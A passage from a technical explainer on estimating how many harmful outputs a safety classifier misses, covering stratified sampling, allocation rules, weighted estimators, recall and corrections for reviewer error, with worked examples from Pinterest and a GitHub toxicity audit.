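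The easiest guess is the score itself, if it is a probability. Liu finds that it often isn't, because developers train classifiers on data with extra harmful examples, and the scores reflect that mix. Recalibration didn't help in choosing strata, but it matters for dividing the labels among them. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested this on image classifiers, using predicted accuracy both to form ten strata and to allocate labels. With uncalibrated predictions, Neyman allocation was sometimes less precise than simple random sampling. With calibrated predictions from a stronger model, it consistently matched or beat random sampling. On one dataset, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to the images on which the model was most confident, even though the model's accuracy on them varied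 considerably, and underrating stratum C would be the same mistake.

Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend proportional allocation as the default, in which each stratum's share of the reviews equals its share of the population. When the strata are large, this can never be less precise than simple random sampling. For missed failures, though, it is hardly better either. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, show that proportional allocation lowers the variance of the estimated rate by

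$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,(p_h - p)^2,$$

where p is the overall rate. When all the rates are close to zero, so are their squared differences. In the example the variance falls by about 1%, and the standard error goes from 436 to 434.

Past audits are a better source, which show how often outputs at each score were failures. Liu describes estimating the rates from these records either by fitting a regression, for example a logistic regression on a smooth function of the score, or by dividing the scores into buckets and taking the failure rate in each. Either way, the auditor has to apply the old audits' weights, and should favour recent reviews, since people trying to get harmful content past a classifier change their methods.

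If past reviewers found no failures in a bucket, its estimated failure rate is zero, so an allocation based on the square root of that rate assigns the bucket no reviews. In the example, even 1,359 reviews in stratum C would find no failures 87% of the time. Then assigning the stratum no reviews would break the rule that no inclusion probability may be zero, and the new audit would collect no data that could correct the error the following year.

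Liu suggests moving the bucket's boundary so that it includes some past failures. Another simple fix is to act as if reviewers had found half a miss in the empty stratum. If the other rates were known, C would then get about 1,605 reviews and the standard error would be 310, close to the best possible. Regression avoids the zero by extending the trend from higher scores down to the low ones, but nothing in the low-score data supports that trend. If some harmful outputs score low because they lack the cues the classifier relies on, the failure rate stops falling at some point while the fitted curve keeps falling, and the guess for C could easily be a hundred times too low.

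With no past data, the auditor can spend part of the budget on a pilot. Kumar and Raj point out that a small pilot gives poor estimates, while a large one leaves few reviews to allocate well. They found that updating the estimates after every small batch gave up to 18% lower variance than a single pilot. But their pilots reviewed 5 to 20 items per stratum. In the example, a pilot of ten reviews per stratum would find nothing 81% of the time.

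Morikawa and colleagues tested pilot-based allocation in a simulated population whose five strata had error rates between 2% and 35%. Allocating once after a small pilot produced as much as 38 times the squared error of the ideal allocation, and sending each further label to the stratum that looked most useful so far produced as much as 79 times. In a test on real online comments, the single pilot's ratio to the ideal rose from 1.3 with 100 labels to 16 with 2,000. This is probably because a stratum with no errors in its pilot appears to have no variance, so it gets none of the extra labels. The rarest errors in the simulation were as common as the failures in stratum A, so pilots should be even less reliable for auditing rare failures.

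If the auditor has no usable guess at the failure rates, giving every stratum the same number of reviews may be the better choice. In the example, equal allocation would find about 14 misses with a standard error of 370, both better than under uniform sampling. This improvement isn't guaranteed, since in Kumar and Raj's tests equal allocation cut the variance by more than half on one dataset but raised it on another under most ways of forming the strata. Equal allocation is optimal only when w_h is the same in every stratum.

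### Minimums and defensive mixtures

An auditor can protect an allocation against bad guesses by setting a minimum number of reviews per stratum. Morikawa and colleagues recommend this partly because an allocation that minimises the error of one overall average may neglect small groups that matter for safety or fairness. But a fixed minimum does little for a very large stratum. The crowded design would meet a minimum of 100 reviews per stratum and still give a miss in C a weight of 9,000.

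A defensive mixture deals with this directly. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed reserving a share λ of the sample for draws from the original population and using the preferred design only for the rest. An output's inclusion probability is then at least λ times what uniform sampling would give it, so its weight is at most 1/λ times the uniform weight. In the example the uniform weight is 500, and reserving a quarter of the reviews caps every weight at 2,000, however badly the auditor has misjudged the strata. Hesterberg also shows that with normalised weights the variance is at most 1/λ times that of simple random sampling, at least in large samples. Applied to the crowded design, the mixture gives:

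| Share sampled uniformly | Reviews in A, B, C | Expected misses found | Largest weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600, 300, 100 | 32 | 9,000 | 915 |
| 10% | 1,442, 288, 270 | 29 | 3,333 | 574 |
| 25% | 1,205, 270, 525 | 24 | 1,714 | 431 |
| 50% | 810, 240, 950 | 17 | 947 | 348 |

Reallocating a tenth of the review budget reduces the number of misses found by about three and cuts the standard error by more than a third. If a quarter is reallocated, the audit is as precise as uniform sampling and finds over 30 times as many misses.

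Hesterberg found the same pattern when he estimated the chance, known to be 1%, that a normally distributed variable exceeds a threshold. Centring the design on that threshold cut the squared error about 36-fold compared with simple sampling. When he used the same draws to estimate the variable's mean, the squared error was several hundred times that of simple sampling. Reserving 10% of the draws for simple sampling (λ = 0.1) kept a 33-fold improvement for the rare event and reduced the error of the mean to about four times that of simple sampling. Hesterberg and Liu both suggest setting λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Hesterberg prefers the higher values when the main design is doubtful or the study has many quantities to estimate.

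Most audits estimate several quantities, since the operator will want a figure for each harm category as well as the total. *Towards Efficient Disaster Response via Cost-effective Unbiased Class Rate Estimation* (2024) warns that the best allocation for one class may be poor for others. Its method rejects any proposed split into strata that would make the estimate for any class less precise than simple random sampling would. For example, if the misses in stratum A are mostly insults and those in C are mostly disguised requests for help with fraud, moving reviews from C to A would improve the estimate for insults but worsen the one for fraud, even if the total became more precise.

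### How many strata, and where to cut

The first few strata bring most of the gain. With Neyman allocation and known rates, the standard error in the example is 436 with one stratum, 330 with two (stratum A and the rest), and 296 with all three.

William Cochran, who wrote the textbook *Sampling Techniques*, concluded that using more than six strata adds little unless the correlation between the stratifying variable and the outcome is above 0.95. In *Evaluation of Model-Assisted Procedures for Stratifying Skewed Populations Using Auxiliary Data*, Sweet and Sigman point out that this assumes prediction errors have the same spread at all values of the stratifying variable, and they cite a population where the conclusion seems not to hold. In their simulations for the US Census Bureau, going from five strata to ten cut the sample needed for a given precision from 811 to 441 when the correlation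 was 0.998, but only from 2,802 to 2,370 when it was 0.89.

When failures are rare, the correlation is far below either figure. In the example, the correlation between a stratum's failure rate and whether an output in it is a failure is about 0.1, because 98% of outputs are harmless even in stratum A. This low correlation is a reason to use few strata, and there are practical reasons too. Kumar and Raj tried two to ten strata and got the best results with six or seven when they used a pilot, because each extra stratum takes a share of the pilot reviews. Liu advises having enough failures in each stratum to estimate a rate, and merging strata that have none. Wide strata also make it easier to combine audits over time, because fewer items change stratum when developers retrain the classifier.

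In 1959, Tore Dalenius and Joseph Hodges published the usual rule for placing stratum boundaries. The auditor counts the outputs in many narrow score bins, takes the square root of each count, adds up the roots from one end of the scale to the other, and divides the total into equal parts. Suppose five bins of equal width contain 640,000, 250,000, 90,000, 10,000 and 10,000 outputs. The square roots are 800, 500, 300, 100 and 100, which sum to 1,800, so the boundaries between three strata should fall where the running total is closest to 600 and 1,200. The running total is 800 after the first bin and 1,300 after the second, so the first two bins each become a stratum and the last three form the third.

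The rule works less well for the scores of unflagged outputs. *Strata Boundary Determination*, a Census Bureau working paper, notes that the rule assumes a continuous distribution. The reasoning guard's scores violate that assumption, since 99.8% of them were zero or one, and ordinary classifiers also score most harmless outputs close to zero. When Sweet and Sigman divided skewed data into 500 bins of equal width, a single bin could contain over half the population. Using bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale, and correcting for their unequal widths on the original scale, reduced the sample needed with ten strata from 533 to 441, but did slightly worse with five strata.

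A deeper problem is that the Dalenius–Hodges rule uses only the scores. It groups outputs with similar scores, which is right if the score closely tracks the outcome, but an auditor cares about the failure rate. The square-root rule suggests instead sorting the outputs by score, adding up the square roots of their expected failure rates, and cutting that total into equal parts. Each stratum then has about the same w_h, so equal allocation is close to optimal. In the example, strata A, B and C contribute about 1,400, 2,850 and 9,000 to the total, so an auditor adding a fourth stratum should split C before dividing A further, even though C's scores look most alike.

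### Matching the design to the purpose

The square-root rule is the right choice for estimating how many failures the classifier missed. If the aim is instead to find failures so that developers can fix them, only the failure rate matters, and the best plan is to review outputs from most to least suspicious. All 2,000 reviews would then go to stratum A and find about 40 misses. This sample can't be used to estimate misses in B or C, and the 40 misses may all be versions of a problem developers already know about.

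An auditor who mainly wants an upper bound should stay closer to uniform sampling, which keeps the largest weight small. By the rule of three, a large stratum in which reviewers find nothing could still contain about three times as many misses as its weight. The largest weight is 500 under uniform sampling, 662 under Neyman allocation and 9,000 in the crowded design.

The goals of estimating the total and finding failures sometimes barely conflict. Suppose users have reported another 200 unflagged outputs, of which 30% are harmful. Because this stratum is so small, Neyman allocation gives it only about 14 reviews, which would find about four failures. Reviewing all 200 would find 60, and the standard error for the whole audit would rise only from 298 to 312.

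## Drawing the sample and weighting the results

Once the auditor has decided how many outputs to review in each stratum, they have to pick those outputs at random. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the million unflagged outputs and find four failures. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* separates what such labels establish alone from what the sampling adds. Alone, they show only that the total number of failures lies between 4 and 998,004, since any unread output could be a failure. The auditor can say more only if they picked the outputs at random, with known probabilities.

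### Ways to draw

The simplest method is to list every output in a stratum and pick a fixed number at random. Each output's inclusion probability is then the number of reviews divided by the size of the stratum. Under the Neyman allocation from the worked example:

| Stratum | Outputs | Reviews | Inclusion probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: near the threshold | 10,000 | 211 | 2.11% | 47 |
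| B: middle scores | 90,000 | 430 | 0.478% | 209 |
| C: low scores | 900,000 | 1,359 | 0.151% | 662 |

This method needs the full list, so if the audit covers a month of traffic, the draw normally has to wait until the month ends.

Poisson sampling avoids the wait. As each output passes the classifier, a program randomly selects it, independently of the others, with the probability set for its stratum, such as 2.11% for stratum A. Reviewers can start at once, and servers don't need to coordinate. But the sample size varies, and here it would average 2,000 and usually fall between about 1,910 and 2,090.

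An auditor can also draw in proportion to a size measure, such as an output's views multiplied by a function of its score. If the auditor draws with replacement, each draw is from the whole population, so the same output can come up twice. At the rates above, that would happen only about four times in 2,000 draws. Repeats are much more common when a few items have most of the views, and then the auditor can't treat drawing with and without replacement as interchangeable. Liu suggests splitting each heavily weighted video into several identical copies, each with a share of the weight, so that it can appear more than once even in a draw without replacement.

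Drawing a fixed number of items without replacement is hard when their selection probabilities must be unequal and exact. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, note that statisticians have proposed several dozen methods. Stratifying avoids the problem because all outputs within a stratum have the same probability of selection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two approaches by fixing strata and then favouring suspicious items within each one. This uses the information in the score while limiting the damage if the score is badly calibrated.

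### Random keys for a stream

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest draws a fixed-size sample from tens of millions of items a day without holding them all in memory. Pinterest wants to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy, so it samples from everything people saw that day, but the method would work equally well on unflagged outputs.

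Each item i gets a size measure

$$z_i = C_i^{\nu}\,(s_i^{\gamma} + \epsilon),$$

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, and ν and γ control how strongly each counts. The small constant ε keeps the measure above zero. Items with no score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content is not left out. The program then draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, computes the key

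$$k_i = \frac{-\ln U_i}{z_i},$$

and keeps the n items with the smallest keys. It only has to remember the best n so far.

The method works as if each item had an alarm that goes off at a random time, and an alarm on an item with twice the size measure tends to ring in half the time. An item's key is the time its alarm rings, and the sample is the first n items to ring. Each item's chance of ringing first is its share of the total size, and after each ring the same rule applies to the items that remain. *WOR and p's* (2020) explains that this is the same as drawing items one after another without replacement, with probability proportional to size.

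In the worked example, size measures of 14, 3.2 and 1 for outputs in strata A, B and C would reproduce the Neyman rates, and the 2,000th smallest key would be about 0.0015. An output with U = 0.99 would enter the sample if it were in stratum A, where its key would be 0.0007, but not if it were in stratum C, where its key would be 0.010.

If τ is the cutoff, an item gets in when −ln U is below z_iτ, which has probability

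$$\pi_i = 1 - e^{-z_i\tau}.$$

τ depends on the same random numbers as the sample, which complicates the weighting. *Multi-Objective Weighted Sampling* (Cohen, 2015) solves this by holding every other item's key fixed. Item i then enters the sample exactly when its key is below the n-th smallest of the other keys. If i is in the sample, that cutoff is the (n + 1)-th smallest key overall, so using this key for τ makes the weighted total exactly unbiased.

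Pinterest stores the n-th smallest key instead, and Dobi and colleagues describe the resulting probabilities as approximate. With equal size measures and a small sampling rate, the estimate is too high by a factor of n/(n − 1) on average. The excess is 0.05% for a sample of 2,000 items, but 11% for a separate sample of ten. An auditor who has stored only the n-th key can fix this by dropping the item with that key and treating the other n − 1 as the sample. *Sampling Sketches for Concave Sublinear Functions of Frequencies* (2019) sets up its unbiased estimator this way.

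A more serious error is possible with very popular items. Dobi and colleagues draw without replacement but mainly present formulas for draws with replacement, and report that the two give similar estimates in large populations. But an item with 0.1% of the total size would come up about ten times in a sample of 10,000 drawn with replacement, and each appearance would count as a tenth of an item. If the sample is drawn without replacement, the item comes up only once, so the with-replacement formula would count it as a tenth of an item in total.

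Sampling in proportion to the square root of the failure rate is optimal, but γ is an exponent on the raw score, so γ = ½ is the right choice only if the score is a true probability. In Pinterest's published simulation, ε is one millionth, so an item scored at zero has about a millionth of the chance of being sampled that an equally viewed item scored at one has. Its inclusion probability is positive, as the theory requires, but in practice reviewers will almost never see it. A defensive mixture would be a safer way to keep low-scoring outputs in the sample.

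### What to log

The auditor should store each sampled output's inclusion probability when drawing the sample rather than reconstruct it later. Suppose a failure was sampled from stratum C, with a weight of 662, and developers then retrain the classifier, after which the same output scores near the threshold. An analyst who looks up the new score would give the failure a weight of 47, which would lower the estimated number of misses by about 600. The auditor should therefore also log the classifier version, the threshold, the stratum boundaries and the number of outputs in each stratum.

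Pinterest saves the sampled items with their weights, the key cutoff, and the versions of the labelling model, prompt and policy. When it changes the model that supplies risk scores, it runs the measurement with both the old and new scores. The two estimates should agree within sampling error, because the scores affect only each item's chance of being drawn. A larger difference suggests a mistake in the weights.

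A random seed lets someone else repeat the draw, which matters most when a company audits itself. A uniform sample of 2,000 from the example has a 47% chance of containing no failures, and a company that could draw a second sample would have a 72% chance of getting at least one with no failures. Fixing the seed before anyone sees the results removes that option. Cohen points out that when the draw uses random keys, a hash function can compute U from an item's identifier. Nobody then has to store the random numbers, and different servers can merge their samples by keeping the smallest keys.

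Reusing the same U also reduces the number of reviews needed when the auditor wants several estimates, such as one that counts replies equally and one that weights them by views, because outputs that enter one sample tend to enter the other. Cohen calculates that in a ten-item example, three such samples would together contain 4.68 distinct items on average, although their individual sizes add up to 8.29.

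### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Let y_i be 1 if output i is a missed failure and 0 otherwise, so that the true total T is the sum of the y_i over all N unflagged outputs. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator adds up the weights of the failures in the sample s:

$$\hat T = \sum_{i \in s} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

To show that it is unbiased, let I_i be 1 if the design selects output i and 0 otherwise. The average of I_i over repeated draws is the inclusion probability π_i. Rewriting the sum over the whole population gives

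$$E[\hat T] = E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = T.$$

The cancellation in the middle requires only that every π_i be positive and that the weights use its true value. It holds even if the classifier's score is useless or the draws are not independent. If the logged probability for a stratum is twice the real one, perhaps because a storage fault lost half its outputs before sampling, the estimate will on average count only half of that stratum's failures.

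Being right on average doesn't make any one estimate close. With Neyman allocation, reviewers in the example can expect about 4.2 failures from stratum A, 0.4 from B and 0.1 from C. A quite ordinary result is four failures in A and none elsewhere, which gives

$$4 \times 47.4 \approx 190$$

missed failures, half the true 380. About 57% of audits would find nothing in B or C, and their estimates would centre on the 200 misses in A. One more failure from B would bring the total to 399, and one from C would bring it to 852.

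### Other versions of the estimate

The **Hansen–Hurwitz estimator** is for draws with replacement. If each draw selects output i with probability p_i, the estimate is

$$\hat T_{HH} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{y_j}{p_j},$$

where the sum runs over draws, so an output that comes up twice counts twice. Each term is right on average by the same argument as above, and therefore so is their mean. Its main attraction is that the draws are independent, which makes the variance easy to estimate.

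The **Hájek estimator** divides the weighted failures by the sum of all the weights in the sample, then multiplies by the population size:

$$\hat T_{H} = N\,\frac{\sum_{i \in s} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \in s} 1/\pi_i}.$$

The Hájek estimator corrects for a sample that is larger or smaller than planned. Suppose moderators cleared 1,000 flagged outputs, and the auditor samples each with a probability of 10%. The sample contains 115 outputs instead of the expected 100, and 46 of them are harmful. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides 46 by 0.1 and gives 460 harmful outputs, although only 40% of the reviewed outputs were harmful. The Hájek estimator applies that 40% to all 1,000 outputs and gives 400.

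Datta and Polson's *Inverse Probability Weighting* revisits an extreme case, Debabrata Basu's story of a circus owner. The owner wants the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one, and plans to multiply the weight of Sambo, an average elephant, by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, giving Sambo a 99% chance and each of the others a chance of 1 in 4,900. Sambo is drawn, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If Jumbo, the largest, had been drawn, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimator is unbiased, but both estimates are absurd. The Hájek version gives 50 times the weight of whichever elephant is drawn.

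The Hájek estimator has a small bias, which *Worth Weighting?* (2017) puts at the order of one over the expected sample size for independent draws. When failures are rare, choosing it over the Horvitz–Thompson estimator makes little difference. In the example, both have a standard error of about 296 under Poisson sampling, the same as with fixed numbers per stratum. At the 40% failure rate of the cleared outputs, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator has 67% more variance under Poisson sampling than with a fixed-size draw, and the Hájek estimator removes nearly all of the excess.

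The Hájek form is also useful when the auditor doesn't know how many outputs a group contains. Pinterest estimates the share of violating views by country, page type and age of content from a single sample. Where the logs give a group's total views, Dobi and colleagues divide by that total, and otherwise they estimate the total from the same sample.

The **post-stratified estimator** works out the failure rate separately in each stratum, using the number of outputs that reviewers actually labelled:

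$$\hat T_{PS} = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{x_h}{n_h}.$$

If the auditor draws a fixed number of outputs from each stratum and reviewers finish them all, the Horvitz–Thompson, Hájek and post-stratified estimates are identical. They differ when reviews are missing. Liu describes how reviews go missing at YouTube, where reviewers may take the highest-scoring videos first to remove bad ones sooner, leaving mostly low-scoring videos unreviewed when the figures are due.

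Suppose the auditor in the example has all the labels for A and B but only 680 of the 1,359 for C. The true total is 380, and the estimates would average roughly:

| Estimate | Average result |
|---|---|
| Horvitz–Thompson, original weights | 335 |
| Original weights, all scaled up by 2,000/1,321 | 507 |
| Hájek | 609 |
| Post-stratified | 380 |

Keeping the original weights counts unread outputs as harmless. Scaling up all the weights overestimates the misses in stratum A, whose reviews were complete, and the Hájek estimator overestimates them even more. Post-stratification is right because it raises only stratum C's weight, from 662 to 1,324. It assumes that, within a stratum, harmful outputs are no more likely than others to be missing a review. If harmful outputs take longer to confirm, even the post-stratified estimate will be too low, and Liu advises waiting until few reviews are outstanding.

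Post-stratification is therefore the sensible default for an audit with a few large strata of known size. It fails if a stratum has no completed reviews, and the auditor must then merge that stratum with another or wait for a review to be completed.

### Variance and effective sample size

Tillé and Wilhelm give a general variance formula that needs the probability that each pair of outputs appears in the sample together. When the auditor samples each stratum separately, it simplifies to

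$$\hat V = \sum_h N_h^2\left(1 - \frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h - 1}, \qquad \hat p_h = \frac{x_h}{n_h}.$$

For Poisson sampling, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate has an even simpler one, in which each failure found adds nearly the square of its weight:

$$\hat V = \sum_{i \in s} y_i\,\frac{1 - \pi_i}{\pi_i^2}.$$

With draws with replacement, the auditor takes the ordinary sample variance of the values y_j/p_j, including the zeros, and divides it by n.

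If reviewers find four failures in A and none elsewhere, the stratified formula gives a standard error of about 93, but the true value is 296. Strata B and C account for most of the true variance, but they add nothing to the estimated variance because reviewers found no failures there. One failure in C would raise the estimated standard error to about 670. The formula is right on average, but most audits get an estimate that is too low and a standard error that makes it look precise. An interval therefore needs a method that allows for failures in strata where reviewers found none.

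Pinterest's dashboards also show an effective sample size, which is meant to be the size of an equally weighted sample that would be about as precise. The usual formula, due to Leslie Kish, uses only the weights w_i = 1/π_i:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in s} w_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i \in s} w_i^2}.$$

(Pinterest multiplies each weight by the item's views.) The Neyman design estimates the number of misses as precisely as about 4,300 uniform reviews would, but the formula gives 1,625, as if unequal sampling had wasted 375 reviews. The crowded design from the previous section, with 80% of its reviews in stratum A, is as precise as about 450 uniform reviews, but the formula gives 123.

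The formula goes wrong because it ignores what the auditor is measuring. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that ignoring this can cause a substantial error, and *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) notes that the same weighted sample may suit one quantity and be disastrous for another. If the auditor used the Neyman sample to estimate the share of outputs written in French, and that share was the same in every stratum, the formula's 1,625 would be correct. When the auditor is counting missed failures, the large weights belong almost entirely to harmless outputs, which add nothing to the total. Dobi and colleagues offer a rough planning formula, the square root of the failure rate divided by the effective sample size. Here it would give a standard error of 484 instead of 296.

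Kish's formula is more informative when applied to the failures alone. Four failures in A have equal weights, so their effective sample size is four. Adding one failure from C lowers it to 1.6, because that single output supplies more than three-quarters of the estimate.

### The GitHub audit

Rahman and colleagues published an audit of this kind for the toxicity labels that Ministral gave to GitHub conversations. People reviewed the 1,874 conversations that the eight-score model selected, which left 122,883 unreviewed. In this study, "unflagged" means these unreviewed conversations, whichever label Ministral gave them. The researchers sampled 5,000 of them, 4,800 labeled non-toxic and 200 labeled toxic.

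Reviewers found 11 wrong labels, a raw error rate of 0.22%. But conversations labelled toxic made up 4% of the sample and well under 1% of the population, and their labels were wrong far more often. The paper corrects for this and reports an estimated 129 errors, or 0.105%. It doesn't print the sizes of the two groups, but they can be worked out, since only one split of the 122,883 gives 129 errors, apart from rounding:

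| Ministral's label | Conversations (inferred) | Reviewed | Wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 122,100 | 4,800 | 4 | 25.4 | 102 |
| Toxic | 780 | 200 | 7 | 3.9 | 27 |
| All | 122,883 | 5,000 | 11 | | 129 |

The sizes are consistent with the paper's other figures. Ministral labelled 805 conversations toxic in total, and reviewers had already reversed 14 of those labels, so at most 791 remained unchecked.

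Only the four errors in the first row are missed failures. They are a minority of the errors found, but after weighting they represent about 102 of the estimated 129 errors. Applying the raw error rate to the whole population would have given an estimate of 270 errors, and dividing those in the proportions found would have made most of them false alarms. The allocation was good because the toxic group received 200 reviews, close to the 195 that Neyman's rule would have assigned it based on the error rates the audit found. However, those 200 reviews contributed nothing to the count of missed toxicity.

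### From missed failures to recall

To calculate recall, the auditor needs the number of harmful outputs the classifier caught as well as the number it missed. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), which evaluates algorithms that identify patients from health records, has reviewers check every patient the algorithm selected and a sample of the rest. The number of true cases among the selected patients needs no weighting. The number among the rest is estimated with a Horvitz–Thompson total, and recall is the first number divided by the sum of the two. If there are too many flagged outputs to check, the auditor samples and weights them as well. Both totals must cover the same period and count outputs in the same way.

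In the worked example, the classifier correctly flagged 1,520 outputs. An estimate of 190 misses gives a recall of 1,520/1,710, or 89%, but the true recall is 80%.

The same calculation gives a recall of 90% for the GitHub dataset. After human corrections, 946 conversations were labelled toxic. An estimated 27 of these were false alarms, which leaves 919 correctly labelled, and about 102 toxic conversations were missed. Rahman and colleagues accurately report that 99.90% of the labels are correct. This is possible even with a tenth of the toxic conversations missed, because so few conversations are toxic. Without the human review, Ministral's recall would have been about 75%.

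Errors in both totals affect the result. Let c₁ and c₀ be their relative standard errors, meaning each standard error divided by its total. If the two samples are independent, the ratio of misses to catches has a relative error of about √(c₁² + c₀²), which is larger than either. Recall itself is less sensitive. Webber's variance formula can be rearranged to give

$$\text{relative error of recall} \approx (1 - \text{recall})\sqrt{c_1^2 + c_0^2},$$

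and for the false negative rate the factor in front is recall instead of one minus recall. If both totals have a relative error of 30%, their ratio has one of 42%. At 20% recall, the relative error of recall is then 34%, worse than either total. At 80% recall it is only 8%, but the false negative rate has the 34%.

So a good classifier's recall can look well measured when its false negative rate is not. In the GitHub audit, the estimated number of misses has a relative error of about 49%. Recall is 90% and the false negative rate is 10%, each with a standard error of about four percentage points, which is nearly half of the false negative rate. The paper's 95% interval for the error rate among conversations labelled non-toxic corresponds to 28 to 260 misses, or recall of 97% to 78%.

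The ratio is also biased, even when both totals are unbiased. *TriDrive* (2026), a test of driver-monitoring systems, notes that its protocol had called such a figure Horvitz–Thompson recall, although it is a ratio of two weighted totals. In Webber's example, an auditor reviews 100 of 2,000 retrieved documents and 100 of 100,000 others. True recall is 25%, but the estimates average 31%, because underestimating the misses raises estimated recall by more than overestimating them by the same amount lowers it. In the worked example with Neyman allocation, the average estimate would be about 82%, close to the true 80%, but about half of audits would produce an estimate of 84% or more.

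## Reviewing the sampled outputs without adding new errors

The estimates so far assume that reviewers judge every sampled output correctly. But reviewers make mistakes, and the weights multiply an output wrongly marked as a failure just as they multiply a real failure.

### Wrong labels in thinly sampled strata

Suppose a reviewer recognises every harmful output but also condemns one harmless output in a thousand, a false positive rate of 0.1%. With the Neyman allocation from the worked example, the results are:

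| Stratum | Real misses | Average phantom misses | Misses added by one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: near the threshold | 200 | 10 | 47 |
| B: middle scores | 90 | 90 | 209 |
| C: low scores | 90 | 900 | 662 |
| All | 380 | 1,000 | |

Only about two of the 2,000 labels would be wrong, but they would raise the average estimate of missed harmful outputs from 380 to 1,380 and lower estimated recall from 80% to 52%. The effect is largest in stratum C because it contains 900,000 outputs, nearly all harmless, and each has a small chance of being wrongly counted as a miss.

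Changing the sampling rates does not reduce the average number of phantom misses, which is always the false positive rate times the number of harmless outputs. The design only determines whether they consist of many small errors or a few large ones. In the crowded design, with 100 reviews in C, about nine audits in ten would have no wrong label there, and in the other one a wrong label would add 9,000 misses. Even with Neyman allocation, the standard error rises from 296 to about 840.

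Dobi and colleagues found the same problem at Pinterest, where an LLM labels the content. When 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. They therefore tune their prompts mainly to avoid false positives. They also report that experts who recheck these false positives usually find borderline material rather than innocent posts. An inflated count may still reflect something users disliked, but it overstates how often content broke the written policy.

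### Reviewers who share the classifier's blind spot

The opposite mistake, marking a harmful output as harmless, usually distorts the estimate less. A reviewer who misses 20% of the harmful outputs in every stratum lowers the average estimate from 380 to 304.

The error is worse if the reviewer overlooks the same failures as the classifier. Suppose the failures in C scored low because they contain no slurs or other obvious cues, and a hurried reviewer passes them for the same reason. If the reviewer recognises 90% of the failures in A and B but only 10% of those in C, the estimate averages 180 + 81 + 9 = 270, and C appears to hold nine misses instead of 90. If the auditor used these results to plan the next audit, they would cut C from 1,359 reviews to about 830, which would make its failures even harder to find.

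An LLM reviewer may be especially prone to this. In the GitHub conversations, for example, Qwen repeated most of Ministral's errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in AI agents' transactions with users. In one case the judge reported no defects, and the paper notes that reweighting such a result cannot recover the true rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

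If the auditor knows how often reviewers err, simple algebra can remove the average effect. Let θ be the true share of failures, d the share of harmful outputs that reviewers recognise (their sensitivity), and f their false positive rate. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the measured share m combines correct detections and false ones:

$$m = d\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

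Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{m - f}{d - f}.$$

For a weighted audit, m is the weighted estimate divided by the number of unflagged outputs. With d = 90% and f = 0.1%, the example would average 1,342 apparent misses in a million outputs, and the correction brings this back to 380.

It works well only if f is known very precisely. When failures are about as rare as reviewers' false positives, or rarer, m is only slightly larger than f, and a small error in f changes most of the difference. If the true f is 0.10%, the corrected figure depends on the auditor's estimate of f as follows:

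| Auditor's estimate of f | Corrected number of misses |
|---|---|
| 0.08% | 602 |
| 0.10% | 380 |
| 0.12% | 158 |
| 0.14% | −65 |

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate turns negative whenever the measured share is below the false positive rate. The usual response is to replace a negative result with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when correcting an LLM's judgements of whether pairs of review comments make similar points. In an audit, the classifier may still have missed failures when the estimate is set to zero, because the auditor could not tell failures from reviewer error.

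Measuring f well enough takes many labels. To estimate a false positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, reviewers would have to label about 25,000 outputs already known to be harmless, more than twelve times the audit's budget. If they labeled 1,000 such outputs without a mistake, f could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, enough for 3,000 phantom misses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had 94 known negatives, of which the LLM got three wrong. That sample was large enough for the paper's purpose, but the exact 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%.

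Low sensitivity is also a problem because it shrinks the correction's denominator, d − f, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this denominator is small. If reviewers recognise only a fifth of harmful outputs, the correction multiplies every sampling error by about five. *Catching One in Five* calculates that if its judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the assumed error rates. The paper presents this range as a rough illustration because it measured the judge's sensitivity per type of defect, not per conversation turn.

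An auditor who uses the correction should include the uncertainty in d and f in the final interval. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) does this by simulating 200,000 plausible sets of error rates, and it does not assume perfect sensitivity just because a small test contained no misses. After correction, its interval for the difference between the two experimental conditions runs from −15 to +20 percentage points.

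### Different error rates in different strata

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies a single pair of error rates to 65,704 comparisons and lists this as a limitation. Uniform error rates are even less plausible in an audit, because outputs near the threshold are harder to judge than outputs that look clearly harmless.

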